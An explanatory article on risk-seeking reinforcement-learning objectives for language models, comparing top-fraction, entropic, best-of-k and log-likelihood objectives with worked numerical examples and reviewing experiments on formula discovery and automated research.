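# Risk-seeking training objectives for AI systems: the trade-off between creative exploration and unwanted or unsafe behaviour

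## What does it mean to train an AI system to seek risk?

A risk-seeking training objective is a rule for training an AI system that gives its best results more weight than a plain average would, and so accepts more failures. Most AI training aims to improve the average result. Researchers have studied alternatives for decades; *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) cites mathematical work on attitudes to risk from 1972. Much of that research tried to make systems more cautious, for instance so that helicopters could learn to fly without crashing. Seeking risk makes sense when a system is searching for something, such as a formula or a faster program, and one excellent find is worth more than any number of decent ones. In *Deep Symbolic Regression*, Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network this way to find short formulas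 that fit a set of data. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) did something similar with a large language model, which they kept training while it worked on a single open problem.

### Reward and reinforcement

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it try actions and scoring the results. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains this with a thermostat. The thermostat reads the room temperature, turns the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule that picks "on" or "off" at each temperature. At first the policy is random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many rounds, the choices that brought reward become more frequent, until the heater comes on when the room is cold and goes off when it is warm.

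For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. An attempt (papers usually say "rollout") is one response, or one whole course of action, sampled from the policy. A verifier, which may be a program, another model or a person, then scores the attempt. Lambert gives the example of a model that has to add up the prime numbers below 20. A short program extracts the final answer and returns a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For computer code, the verifier can be a set of tests that the code must pass. An explanation of an economic concept has no answer key, so developers train a second model on human preferences and use it to score the explanation.

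In each training cycle, the model makes several attempts at each of many questions, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters towards the attempts that scored well. As Petersen and colleagues describe it, training compares each reward with a baseline, such as a running average of recent rewards, then raises the probability of attempts above the baseline and lowers the probability of those below it. This procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent but includes no method for doing better. What the model learns therefore depends heavily on the score, and on how training combines the scores of many attempts into the single number it is meant to increase.

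Training usually maximizes the expected reward, which is the average reward over all the attempts the policy could make, weighted by their probability. For language models, the standard objective, as given in *What should post-training optimize?* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026), also subtracts a penalty when the model drifts far from its starting point. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

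Expected reward is the default because people use most policies again and again, and over many uses the average is what they get. It is also convenient for training, because the mean over a batch of attempts gives an unbiased estimate of the direction in which to adjust the parameters. In tasks with many steps, expected reward also lets a training method solve the problem piece by piece, because every part of a best plan is itself a best plan. This property is called the Bellman optimality principle, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an overview of the field, points out that it generally fails once the objective takes risk into account. Suppose a two-step game is won only if the total score reaches 10. If the first step scored 9, the best second step is a guaranteed 1, but if the first step scored 5, the best second step is a long shot at another 5. The method therefore can't choose the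 second step without knowing what the first one scored.

Learning can become slower as well. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) analyses the reward that an algorithm forgoes while it is still learning. This loss grows polynomially with the length of the task under an expected-reward objective, but exponentially with both the length and the strength of the risk attitude under a risk-seeking or risk-averse one. These difficulties matter less in ordinary language-model training, where a whole response usually counts as one step, but they return with agents that act over many turns.

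### Three attitudes to risk

When a policy attempts the same task many times, its rewards form a distribution, with some attempts at the bottom, most in the middle and perhaps a few far above the rest. A risk-neutral objective is the expected reward, which is the mean of that distribution and, in García and Fernández's definition, neglects the variance. A risk-averse objective gives low rewards more weight than the mean does, while a risk-seeking objective gives more weight to the upper tail, the rare attempts with the highest rewards. Some objectives cover all three attitudes with one adjustable parameter. They seek risk when the parameter is positive, avoid it when the parameter is negative and approach the ordinary expected reward as the parameter approaches zero.

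In a hypothetical example, policy A scores 0.6 on every attempt. Policy B scores 1.0 one time in ten and 0.4 the rest of the time, for a mean of 0.46. A is the better choice for a single attempt.

If each policy makes ten attempts and only the best counts, A still scores 0.6. The chance that all ten of B's attempts miss is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35, so B's best attempt scores 1.0 with a probability of about 0.65 and 0.4 otherwise, for an average of about 0.79. Researchers call the expected highest reward among k attempts best-of-k. B overtakes A at four attempts, averaging 0.61, compared with 0.56 at three.

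| What the objective counts | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all attempts (risk-neutral) | 0.6 | 0.46 |
| Average of the worst tenth (risk-averse) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Average of the best tenth (risk-seeking) | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Best of ten attempts (risk-seeking) | 0.6 | 0.79 |

The measure in the second row is known in finance as conditional value at risk (CVaR), and the third row applies the same calculation to the best outcomes instead of the worst. Here the risk-neutral and risk-averse objectives both favour A, but they can favour different options. If B reached 1.0 half the time, its mean would rise to 0.7 and a risk-neutral objective would favour it. Its worst tenth would still average 0.4, so a risk-averse objective would still favour A.

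According to *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013), economics treats a preference for the safer choice as rational even when it brings in less on average, as with an investor who picks a savings account over stocks, and treats a preference for the gamble as irrational. This makes sense for someone who has to live with whatever result they get. People who can make ten attempts and keep only the best lose only the effort spent on the other nine. For them, preferring the gamble is the ordinary preference for a higher average, applied to the best result from each batch of ten instead of to each attempt.

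B's advantage depends on two conditions. First, someone must be able to tell the 1.0 from the 0.4s, because a random pick from B's ten attempts averages only 0.46. Second, B's success must be hard to repeat. If training could make B succeed every time, the resulting policy would rank first under all of these objectives and there would be no trade-off. The attitudes conflict when the bolder approach keeps failing most of the time, or when training would abandon it before it became reliable.

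### Spread, exploration, novelty and danger

In ordinary speech, "risk" means the chance of harm. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act similarly defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. In the phrase "risk-seeking objective", however, the word refers to uncertain rewards. A system can seek risk, explore or produce novelty without doing the other two, though people discussing the subject often assume that a system that does one does all three.

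A model's rewards can vary widely without it doing anything creative or dangerous. For example, a model that answers a familiar trivia question by the equivalent of a coin toss scores 1 half the time and 0 the other half, which is the widest possible spread on a scale from 0 to 1. It produces no new answers, gathers no information, and harms nobody.

Exploration means trying outputs or actions whose results are uncertain, to find better ones. A system can explore even when the rewards don't vary. Lambert's thermostat might try a second heating schedule that keeps the room in the right temperature range just as well as the first. The reward is 1 either way, but the trial shows how fast the room warms up, which may help when the weather changes.

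Seeking out randomness can also be mistaken for exploration. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) addresses a well-known example. Some training methods reward an agent, the system that acts, for encountering things it predicts badly, on the theory that surprising things are worth learning about. If a television in the agent's surroundings shows static, the agent may watch it indefinitely, because static is always surprising even though there is nothing to learn from it. The paper distinguishes uncertainty that more data can reduce (epistemic) from noise that no amount of data will remove (aleatoric), and its method rewards improvement in prediction instead of error. A second network estimates what the prediction error was before the latest update, and the agent's reward is that estimate minus the current error. The agent gets roughly no reward for watching static, because its predictions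 don't improve. Agents trained this way explored more of a 3D maze and scored higher in Atari games than agents trained with the existing methods.

A program that prints forty random letters almost certainly produces a string no one has written before, but it scores zero every time and leads to nothing useful. Code can also look newer than it is. *CURIO* (2026), a paper on curiosity-driven training, points out that two long programs can differ greatly on the surface and still follow the same strategy, and that even a large prediction error does not establish that an output is new in meaning.

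Finally, a system can be perfectly consistent and still be dangerous. A medical assistant that recommends the same fatal dose of a drug every time shows no variation, does not explore and says nothing original. García and Fernández make this objection to research that equates risk with variance, since a policy with a small variance can still produce a large risk. The reward may not reflect the danger either, because a verifier scores only what its designers built it to check.

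A risk-seeking objective directly changes only one of the four, the weight that training gives to high rewards within the spread. It is less clear whether this leads to more exploration. *CURIO* warns that updates which strongly favour high-reward attempts can concentrate a policy on the constructions that already work. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) instead blames training on expected reward, which it says penalises variance, so that the model settles on a narrow set of safe changes and its best result stops improving early. Taken literally, that is an overstatement, since the mean does not depend on variance, and B loses to A because its average is lower. The practical concern still holds, because a bold approach usually starts with a low average, and training on the mean will make it rarer before it has had a chance to succeed.

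The danger of risk-seeking training depends mostly on where the system makes its attempts. A formula that fits the data badly wastes a little computing time, while a bad manoeuvre can destroy a real helicopter. García and Fernández found that most exploration methods do not account for this difference.

### A reusable policy or a single result

Whether a low average matters depends on what the designer wants to keep from training. Usually that is the policy, meaning the trained model itself. A company releases the model, millions of people ask it questions, and each of them receives one answer. A user who receives a poor answer doesn't benefit from the brilliant one the model would have given on the ninth try.

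A search for a discovery aims to produce a single output. Yuksekgonul and colleagues define a discovery as a candidate solution whose reward exceeds that of the best solution known so far. Their method samples 512 solutions at each of 50 training steps, 25,600 in all, and returns the highest-scoring one, at a cost of roughly $500. Training changes the model's parameters only as "a means towards this end". They argue that the model may have a very low expected reward as long as it beats the record once, because nobody will deploy it afterwards.

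They also show why the average is a poor guide in such a search. Suppose the fastest known version of a small program for graphics chips runs in 2,000 microseconds. Cutting that to 1,900 might take a breakthrough. If the reward is one divided by the running time, the breakthrough scores only about 5% more than a copy of the existing record, and training on the average will hardly distinguish the two. Training improves the average, but people judge the outcome by the best sample. Petersen and colleagues had called this mismatch the "expectation problem".

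The same confusion has arisen in the study of human groups. In *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, Ulrich, Girotra and Terwiesch (2010) noted that earlier research had judged groups by the number or average quality of their ideas, although most organisations want a few great ones. They measured the quality of the best ideas instead.

Many uses of language models fall between these cases. Li and colleagues study models that stay in service but make several attempts at every prompt, after which a verifier picks the one that the user sees. The policy has to work across many prompts, but its performance on each prompt depends on the upper tail of its attempts. Misses do little harm as long as the verifier catches them. Without the verifier, or if the same model acts directly in the world with one attempt at each task, B's expected result is again its average of 0.46. Designers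 can ignore failures only if they actually discard the policy or filter its outputs.

Designers therefore have to decide when to train for the rare best result, weighing how much the best results improve against how much the same training reduces reliability and safety.

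## How do risk-seeking objectives change what a model learns?

Risk-neutral and risk-seeking objectives use the same training cycle. Once the attempts have their scores, the training program gives each one a weight, which papers call its advantage. The weight is positive if the attempt should become more likely and negative if it should become less likely. In symbols, the program moves the model's parameters in the direction

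E[ w(y) · ∇log π(y) ]

Here y is an attempt, π(y) is the probability the policy assigns to it, and E is the average over the policy's attempts. The term ∇log π(y) is the change in the parameters that raises the probability of y fastest. For expected reward, the weight w(y) is the reward r(y) minus the mean reward. Using this weight gives REINFORCE, a 1992 method that most current training methods for language models build on.

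Changing the objective only requires changing w(y), so a designer can often do it by editing a line or two of an existing program. Researchers have derived these weights in four main ways.

### Averaging only the top attempts

In their search for formulas, Petersen and colleagues maximized the mean of the best fraction ε of attempts:

J = E[ r | r ≥ q ]

The threshold q is the reward that only a fraction ε of attempts reach. The gradient, meaning the direction of steepest improvement, is

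∇J = E[ (r − q) · ∇log π(y) | r ≥ q ]

In practice, the program sorts a batch of rewards, finds the threshold q, and gives each attempt above it a weight of (r − q)/ε and every other attempt a weight of zero. With ε at 5%, the model learns from the top 50 formulas in a batch of 1,000, and how bad the other 950 were has no effect. REINFORCE normally allows many choices of baseline, but here the baseline has to be q, which rises as the model improves. Petersen and colleagues adapted the proof from risk-averse training, which uses the worst fraction of attempts.

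### Averaging an exponential of the reward

The entropic objective uses every attempt but counts high rewards far more heavily:

J = (1/β) · log E[ exp(βr) ]

At a β of 5, a reward of 0.9 counts about 7.4 times as much as a reward of 0.5. The logarithm and the division by β then convert the result back into units of reward. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the limits of J. J approaches the expected reward as β approaches zero and the lowest possible reward as β goes to minus infinity. As β goes to plus infinity, J approaches the highest possible reward because the largest term dominates the average.

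For small β, J is roughly the mean reward plus β/2 times the variance, so for the same mean, more varied rewards give a higher J. *Follow the Winners* (2026) gives exact values for several reward distributions, and for a normal (bell-shaped) distribution this formula holds at every β. The effect of β depends on the reward scale, so a β of 5 on rewards from 0 to 1 has the same effect as a β of 0.05 on rewards from 0 to 100.

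The formula comes from the theory of exponential utility. A utility function measures how much someone values each outcome, and J is the guaranteed reward they would value as much as the gamble. Howard and Matheson applied exponential utility to sequential decisions in 1972, and control engineers later used it, mostly with the sign that makes the objective risk-averse. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (2022) derives a version of REINFORCE from the same formula.

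Differentiating J gives each attempt the weight

w(y) = (1/β) · ( exp(βr) / E[exp(βr)] − 1 )

This weight is positive exactly when r is greater than J, so an attempt must beat a value above the average to become more likely, not just the average as under expected reward. Yuksekgonul and colleagues omit the factor 1/β, which changes only the size of the step, and subtract a KL penalty from the weight. They found that a large β made early training unstable, while a small β made the weights vanish later, when the remaining improvements were tiny. They therefore let β vary under a limit on the KL divergence.

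### Taking the best of k attempts

The measures pass@k and best-of-k can also serve as training objectives. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and its gradient is k(1 − p)^(k−1) times the gradient of p. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, point out that this multiplier is never negative. On any one prompt, training for pass@k therefore pushes in the same direction as ordinary training, only harder or more gently. With k at 16, the multiplier is about 14 for a problem that the model solves 1% of the time and about 0.0005 for one that it solves half the time.

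When rewards are graded, the objective is best-of-k. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) expresses the gradient of this objective in terms of "expected improvement", the average amount by which an attempt beats the best of k − 1 others, counting zero whenever it fails to beat them. An attempt that never beats the others therefore has an expected improvement of zero, even if its score is good.

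Estimating this from a batch is hard because the value of one attempt depends on which others are sampled with it. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a maths problem, one of them is right, and k is 2. The estimator in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) gives the right answer a weight of 1/2 and each wrong answer 1/6, because a wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of being paired with the right one. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) points out that this is odd, because training then moves the model towards some incorrect answers, although it does improve pass@k over many batches.

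By contrast, an earlier estimator by Tang and colleagues credits a success only when it is the only one in the batch, as *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows for pass/fail rewards. If two attempts succeed, both get zero credit because neither was necessary, and the model learns nothing from the batch. Takashiro and colleagues subtract a baseline that makes the weights in every batch sum to zero. In training a small Llama model, this cut gradient variance by 77% compared with Walder and Karkhanis's method.

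*OrderGrad* (Parmas, Kim and colleagues, 2026) generalizes the idea. It sorts the rewards in each group of k attempts and multiplies each reward by a weight that depends only on its rank. Equal weights give the expected reward, and putting all the weight on the top rank gives best-of-k. Weighting the bottom few ranks gives a risk-averse objective. Spreading the weight over the top few ranks still favours the upper tail but is less noisy than relying on a single attempt.

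Another difficulty is that k may be much larger in deployment than in training. A company might let a deployed model make hundreds of attempts at a question but pay for only a handful per question in training. Li and colleagues therefore extrapolate from a small batch. They assume that the top of the reward distribution follows a normal curve, measure the mean and spread of the batch's best attempts, and predict the best of N attempts as that mean plus the spread times a factor that grows with N. Their weights therefore reward attempts both for exceeding a threshold and for stretching the tail upwards. The prediction depends on the normal curve, which can't be right near a hard ceiling, such as a maximum test score.

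### Using the logarithm of the chance of success

Best-of-k requires the designer to choose k. Two related methods from 2026 avoid the choice. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, maximize log p, the logarithm of the chance of success, instead of p itself. They call the method MaxRL. Its gradient is the gradient of p divided by p, so success counts more where it is rare. Expanding the logarithm as a series shows how it relates to pass@k:

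∇log p = ∇pass@1 + (1/2)∇pass@2 + (1/3)∇pass@3 + …

Expected reward is only the first term of the series. REINFORCE adds up the contributions of the successful attempts and divides by the number of attempts, while MaxRL divides by the number of successes. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets a weight of 1 under MaxRL and 1/8 under REINFORCE. With N attempts, MaxRL estimates the first N terms of the series, so extra attempts change the objective, whereas under REINFORCE they only reduce the noise. With MaxRL, the model also keeps learning from problems it has half mastered. At a 50% success rate and 16 attempts, MaxRL doubles the ordinary gradient, while pass@16 reduces it almost to zero.

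All these objectives have the same form when rewards are pass or fail. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular weighting schemes each maximize some increasing function of p, the probability of passing. REINFORCE maximizes p itself. GRPO, a widely used method that compares attempts at the same prompt and divides by the standard deviation of their rewards, comes close to maximizing the arcsine of the square root of p, so common practice is not exactly risk-neutral either. *Follow the Winners* shows that with only two possible rewards, the average of any utility function is a straight-line function of p. Every attitude to risk therefore gives the same ranking of policies on a single pass/fail problem. The rankings can differ only when there are at least three levels of reward or when the model has to balance several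 problems.

TailRL, from Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, extends MaxRL to graded rewards by treating each possible score as a pass mark. Let p(τ) be the chance that an attempt scores above τ. For rewards between 0 and 1, the expected reward equals the average of p(τ) over all pass marks, and TailRL maximizes the average of log p(τ). Its gradient again combines all the best-of-k gradients with weights of 1/k:

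∇J = ∇best-of-1 + (1/2)∇best-of-2 + (1/3)∇best-of-3 + …

To estimate it, the program divides one unit of credit at each pass mark equally among the attempts that scored higher. The reward scale still matters, because weighting some pass marks more than others is equivalent to transforming the rewards.

### One batch under five objectives

Suppose a model makes four attempts, which score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. Training to maximise expected reward weights each attempt by its score minus the mean of 0.5, which gives −0.3, −0.1, 0 and 0.4.

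With β = 5, the entropic objective's exponentials are about 2.7, 7.4, 12.2 and 90.0, which average 28.1. Dividing each by the average and subtracting 1 gives −0.90, −0.74, −0.57 and 2.21 (without the factor 1/β).

In TailRL, all four attempts clear the pass marks from 0 to 0.2, so each gets a quarter of that credit, or 0.05. Three attempts split the credit from 0.2 to 0.4, two split the credit from 0.4 to 0.5, and the best attempt gets all the credit from 0.5 to 0.9. The totals are 0.05, 0.117, 0.167 and 0.567. Subtracting their average, 0.225, centres the weights on zero.

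| Objective | Scored 0.2 | Scored 0.4 | Scored 0.5 | Scored 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | −0.30 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Top half, threshold at 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Entropic, β = 5 | −0.90 | −0.74 | −0.57 | 2.21 |
| Best-of-2, centred | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.10 | 0.43 |
| TailRL, centred | −0.18 | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.34 |

The rows use different scales, so only the signs and proportions within a row are informative. Expected reward doesn't push the probability of the merely good attempt, which scored 0.5, up or down, while the entropic, best-of-2 and TailRL objectives push it down. Under the entropic objective, the break-even score is about 0.67, well above the batch average. The top-half objective gives the 0.5 attempt no weight, but its probability will still tend to fall, since probabilities must sum to 1 and the best attempt's is rising.

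None of these objectives sets a fixed score that counts as mediocre. In a batch with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, each of the last three objectives would make the 0.5 attempt more likely. A model trained this way abandons a decent approach after finding a clearly better one even once.

### Different routes to the same best policy

Suppose that a given response always earns the same reward and that the policy can assign any probabilities to responses. The best policy under expected reward then produces the highest-scoring response every time. No other policy has a greater chance of exceeding any pass mark, so this one is also best under the entropic, best-of-k and TailRL objectives, and under risk-averse ones. The top-fraction objective, however, reaches its maximum once a fraction ε of attempts achieve the top score, regardless of how the rest score.

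Under these conditions, training that succeeds completely removes the spread of rewards, so a risk-seeking objective doesn't teach a model to prefer risk. The choice of objective still matters because real training stops long before that point, and the model's behaviour until then depends on the objective.

Suppose a model gives a useless response (reward 0) 30% of the time, a decent one (0.6) 69% of the time and an excellent one (1.0) 1% of the time. The average reward is 0.424, so both better responses have positive weights. Each response's total push is its probability times its weight. This is about 0.121 for the decent response and 0.006 for the excellent one, because the decent response is 69 times as common. The decent response gains so much that the excellent one's probability falls, even though its weight is positive. With the entropic objective at a β of 10 (again without the factor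 1/β), the push is 0.43 for the excellent response and −0.13 for the decent one.

Jiang and colleagues proved in general that whenever the second-best response beats the worst, there are some starting policies from which a step of ordinary training makes the best response less likely. A step with a large enough β always makes it more likely. They illustrated this with a choice among 100 actions, starting the policy close to an action worth 0.6 when another was worth 1.0. Ordinary training and training with β below 4 stayed at 0.6, while higher values of β reached 1.0. They also proved that beyond some point a larger β slows improvement, because the factor 1/β in their weights shrinks the steps.

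These calculations assume that every response's probability is known, but in practice training uses only a sample of responses. In a batch of 16 attempts, a response with a probability of 1% is absent 85% of the time, and no objective can reward an attempt that the model never made. Risk-seeking weights determine how much the model learns from a rare success when one appears. They also make training noisier, because a few attempts receive most of the weight.

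The routes also differ because the model uses the same parameters to answer every prompt, so training harder on one prompt changes its answers to others. Training for pass@k can therefore lower pass@1 overall, even though for any single prompt, raising one also raises the other.

When the policy is constrained, the objective can also change which policy training ends with. A KL penalty, for example, prevents the model from putting all its probability on one response, so the objective determines how best to use the limited change. Walder and Karkhanis illustrate this with a policy that picks numbers from a normal distribution. Training can move the centre of the distribution, but the standard deviation stays at 0.1. The reward is the square of the number up to 1, and zero beyond it. For a single attempt, the best centre is about 0.86, which leaves a margin for error. When only the best of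 k attempts counts, the best centre moves closer to 1 as k grows. More of the attempts then overshoot and score zero, but the best one lands nearer to 1.

### Does expected reward itself cause collapse?

Researchers usually blame insufficient exploration when a model's attempts narrow to a few kinds. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the objective. They consider the simplest case, in which a policy chooses directly among outcomes and training follows the exact gradient. If outcome i has probability p(i) and advantage a(i), its reward minus the average, then

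rate of change of log( p(i)/p(j) ) = p(i)a(i) − p(j)a(j)

Suppose two outcomes are equally good, each 0.3 above the average, and the policy produces the first 20% of the time and the second 10%. Training on expected reward multiplies each outcome's push by its current probability, which gives 0.06 for the first and 0.03 for the second. The first therefore becomes even more likely relative to the second, and its higher probability then widens the gap further. This happens even without sampling error or a lack of exploration.

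Their remedy is to divide each reward by the outcome's probability, which they estimate from how often the outcome appears in the batch. The policy then settles on probabilities proportional to the rewards. If the four attempts from the table were the only possible outcomes, it would produce them 10%, 20%, 25% and 45% of the time. This prevents collapse and preserves variety, but it does not favour the upper tail, and the model would still give the worst answer one time in ten.

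As worse outcomes disappear, the average reward approaches that of the remaining good outcomes, so their advantages shrink towards zero and training reinforces them less. The claim that collapse is inevitable and exponentially fast is therefore too strong. The paper also claims that the outcome that leads early will dominate permanently, but Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) find in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that a policy can recover, though it may take extremely long.

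Huang and colleagues measure "coverage", the average number of attempts a model needs to produce one of the best responses. They construct a problem in which the starting model needs at most six attempts. REINFORCE then steadily raises the average reward, but the number of attempts needed grows exponentially as the target comes closer to the optimum. The best response becomes so rare that it contributes almost nothing to the gradient, and progress stalls for an exponentially long time. This happens even with exact gradients and a separate parameter for every response, so noise and shared parameters can't be the cause.

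A KL penalty that ties the model to its starting point doesn't stop the best response from becoming very unlikely. The penalty has to be weak to let the model get close to the optimum, and a weak penalty starts to counteract the decline only after the best response has almost vanished. Huang and colleagues keep expected reward as the objective but propose a strong penalty that measures change from a recent version of the model, updating that reference version repeatedly. Each stretch of training then makes a small, safe improvement.

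Their theorem shows that collapse can happen on a specially constructed problem. They expect it to happen in ordinary training too, but do not prove this. The theorem supports Sinha and colleagues' view that better exploration alone may not be enough, since collapse occurs even with perfect information. It also weakens the case that risk-seeking objectives are the only solution, because changing the penalty can also preserve rare good responses.

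### When training produces a real gambler

The objectives share a best policy only if each response has a fixed reward. When rewards depend partly on chance, the policy can choose a response but not the reward it receives, so the objectives may lead to different policies even after unlimited training.

Suppose one action always earns 0.5 and another earns 1 with a probability of 10% and otherwise nothing. Their expected rewards are 0.5 and 0.1, so ordinary training favours the sure thing. Under the entropic objective at a β of 10, the gamble is worth

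(1/10) · log( 0.9 + 0.1 · exp(10) ) ≈ 0.77

and the sure thing is still worth 0.5. The gamble overtakes it at a β of about 4.4. It also wins under best-of-k from seven attempts upwards, and under the top-fraction objective when ε is below 20%. A model that learned perfectly from any of these objectives would take the gamble every time and fail nine times in ten.

*Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) describes the mechanism for tasks with many steps. The entropic gradient averages over events using "twisted" probabilities instead of the real ones. These are found by multiplying the real chance of each course of events by the exponential of β times its reward. They are too optimistic when β is positive and too pessimistic when it is negative. In the example above, the twisted chance of winning is over 99.9%, so the model learns as if it would almost always win.

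A noisy verifier can have the same effect. Suppose response A always scores 0.5, while B's scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2. At a β of 10, the objective values B at 0.4 + 5 × 0.04 = 0.6, so it favours the worse response because that response's score varies more. Petersen and colleagues found that their method still reliably recovered the right formula when they added random noise to the rewards. However, they added the same amount of noise to every formula, so the noise didn't favour any formula over another.

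Uncertainty about the reward can also make variety worthwhile. Walder and Karkhanis cite a result by Koyamada and colleagues that maximizing the best of several attempts under an uncertain reward leads to a policy that deliberately varies its choices. For example, if a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes and the model has two attempts to find it, always opening the same box succeeds half the time, while choosing at random for each attempt succeeds three times in four. The spread in results comes from trying different things, and the average result of a single attempt stays the same.

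### Bonuses for entropy and novelty

Designers can also encourage exploration by paying for it directly. The entropy of a policy measures how evenly it spreads its probability:

H = −Σ π(y) · log π(y)

The entropy H is highest when all responses are equally likely. If λH is added to the expected reward, where λ sets the size of the bonus, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r/λ). With λ at 0.2 and only the four attempts from the table to choose from, those probabilities are about 2%, 7%, 11% and 80%. Equally good responses get equal probabilities, so the bonus does more than delay the collapse that Sinha and colleagues describe. But the model never stops producing the worst response, whereas risk-seeking objectives would eventually put all the probability on the best one.

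An entropy bonus rewards variety in what the model produces, regardless of quality, so two wordings of the same wrong answer increase entropy as much as two different ideas would. The entropic objective, despite its similar name, rewards spread in the scores. Under this objective or the best-of-k objective, the second wording adds nothing unless it scores higher.

Novelty bonuses, which reward rare or surprising outcomes, can help when every attempt in a batch scores zero. Centred risk-seeking weights are then all zero too, so they don't change the model, but a bonus for rarely tried outcomes still gives it a direction. As Takashiro and colleagues note, any such bonus adds a second goal that designers must balance carefully against the reward. If the bonus is too large, the model pursues variety and does worse at the task.

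The two discovery methods from the previous section use both approaches. Petersen and colleagues add an entropy bonus to their top-fraction objective. Yuksekgonul and colleagues put the exploration bonus outside the training objective, in the rule that chooses which earlier solution the model tries to improve next. That rule scores each solution by the best result it has led to so far, plus a bonus that shrinks each time the model returns to that solution.

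## Do they produce more useful discoveries?

The most informative experiments change only the training objective. Petersen and colleagues ran an early one in 2019 on the Nguyen benchmark, a set of 12 formulas commonly used to compare methods for recovering formulas from data. The program is given only data points and must find the formula that produced them. A run succeeds only if algebra software confirms that the program's best formula is exactly equivalent to the original.

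The team trained one version of its network with the risk-seeking, top-fraction objective and another with the standard objective, expected reward. Each run tested two million candidate formulas, and the team made 100 runs per target formula with different random seeds. The risk-seeking version recovered the target formula in 83.6% of runs and the standard version in 46.7%.

Almost all of the difference came from six of the formulas. The risk-seeking version found x⁶ + x⁵ + x⁴ + x³ + x² + x in every run, while the standard version found it in 1% of runs. For √x the rates were 96% and 5%. Both versions found five other formulas in at least 96% of runs and never found the last one.

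For √x, the team also compared rewards over the course of training. By the end, the standard version had the higher average reward across a whole batch of formulas, but the risk-seeking version had the higher average among its top formulas, and its best formula was better. The standard version's top results stopped improving early, while the risk-seeking version's kept improving until training ended.

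A third version kept a list of the best formulas found so far and trained the network to imitate them. It succeeded in 75.2% of runs, and the formula √x alone accounted for three quarters of its shortfall against the risk-seeking version. Much of the benefit may therefore come from concentrating on the best attempts, by whatever method. Eureqa, a commercial program, did better than the risk-seeking version on log(x + 1) + log(x² + 1), recovering it in 85% of runs, against 35%.

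All 12 answers were known in advance, which made success easy to check but meant that the program could only rediscover things.

### When the average improves and the best result does not

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (January 2026), Si, Yang and colleagues tried average-reward training on open-ended problems. In their system, one language model proposes better ways to train other language models, a second model turns each proposal into code, and a cluster of graphics chips runs the experiment. The two tasks were to improve the early training of a small model and the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to solve maths problems.

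The proposing model, Qwen3-30B, was trained with standard GRPO. On the maths task, the reward for an idea was the resulting model's accuracy. The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds of training on that task, and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds on the other. The highest reward in each round fluctuated on both tasks, with no upward trend.

An idea scored zero if the second model could not turn it into working code, and ideas that followed longer reasoning failed this way more often. Si and colleagues think that longer reasoning led to more complex ideas, so the model learned to reason less and propose simpler things. On the early-training task, it settled on swapping one standard component for another and averaging recent copies of a model's parameters. These two ideas made up 51 of the 128 proposals in the first round and 119 of 128 in the last. The average score could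 therefore rise because fewer experiments crashed, even though the best ideas did not steadily improve.

This is what one would expect if training on the average makes bold ideas rarer before they have had a chance to succeed. However, Si and colleagues did not train the same model with a risk-seeking objective, so the experiment shows the problem but not whether such an objective would fix it. They did try showing the model its earlier proposals, rewarding longer reasoning and penalising similar proposals, but they saw no clear gain in the first rounds and stopped each trial early.

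Evolutionary search, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged, got better results. In each round, the model receives some ideas that beat the starting point and generates variants that combine their strengths. It also generates completely different ideas. Within ten rounds, this raised accuracy on the maths task from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course that had set the same problem. On the other task, it cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, though the human record was 2.1 minutes.

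The search used stronger models than Qwen3-30B, including Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5, so these figures don't show that search beats training. The model reached 69.4% by finding that a simpler version of the standard method worked better in this setting and then carefully tuning it, rather than through a bold idea.

### New records, and how much the objective contributed

The same month, Yuksekgonul and colleagues published results from TTT-Discover, their method of training a model on one open problem with the entropic objective. They reported results for every problem they attempted and compared each with the best of 25,600 samples from the same model without this training.

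| Problem | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | Untrained model, best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul kernel on an H100 chip, microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |
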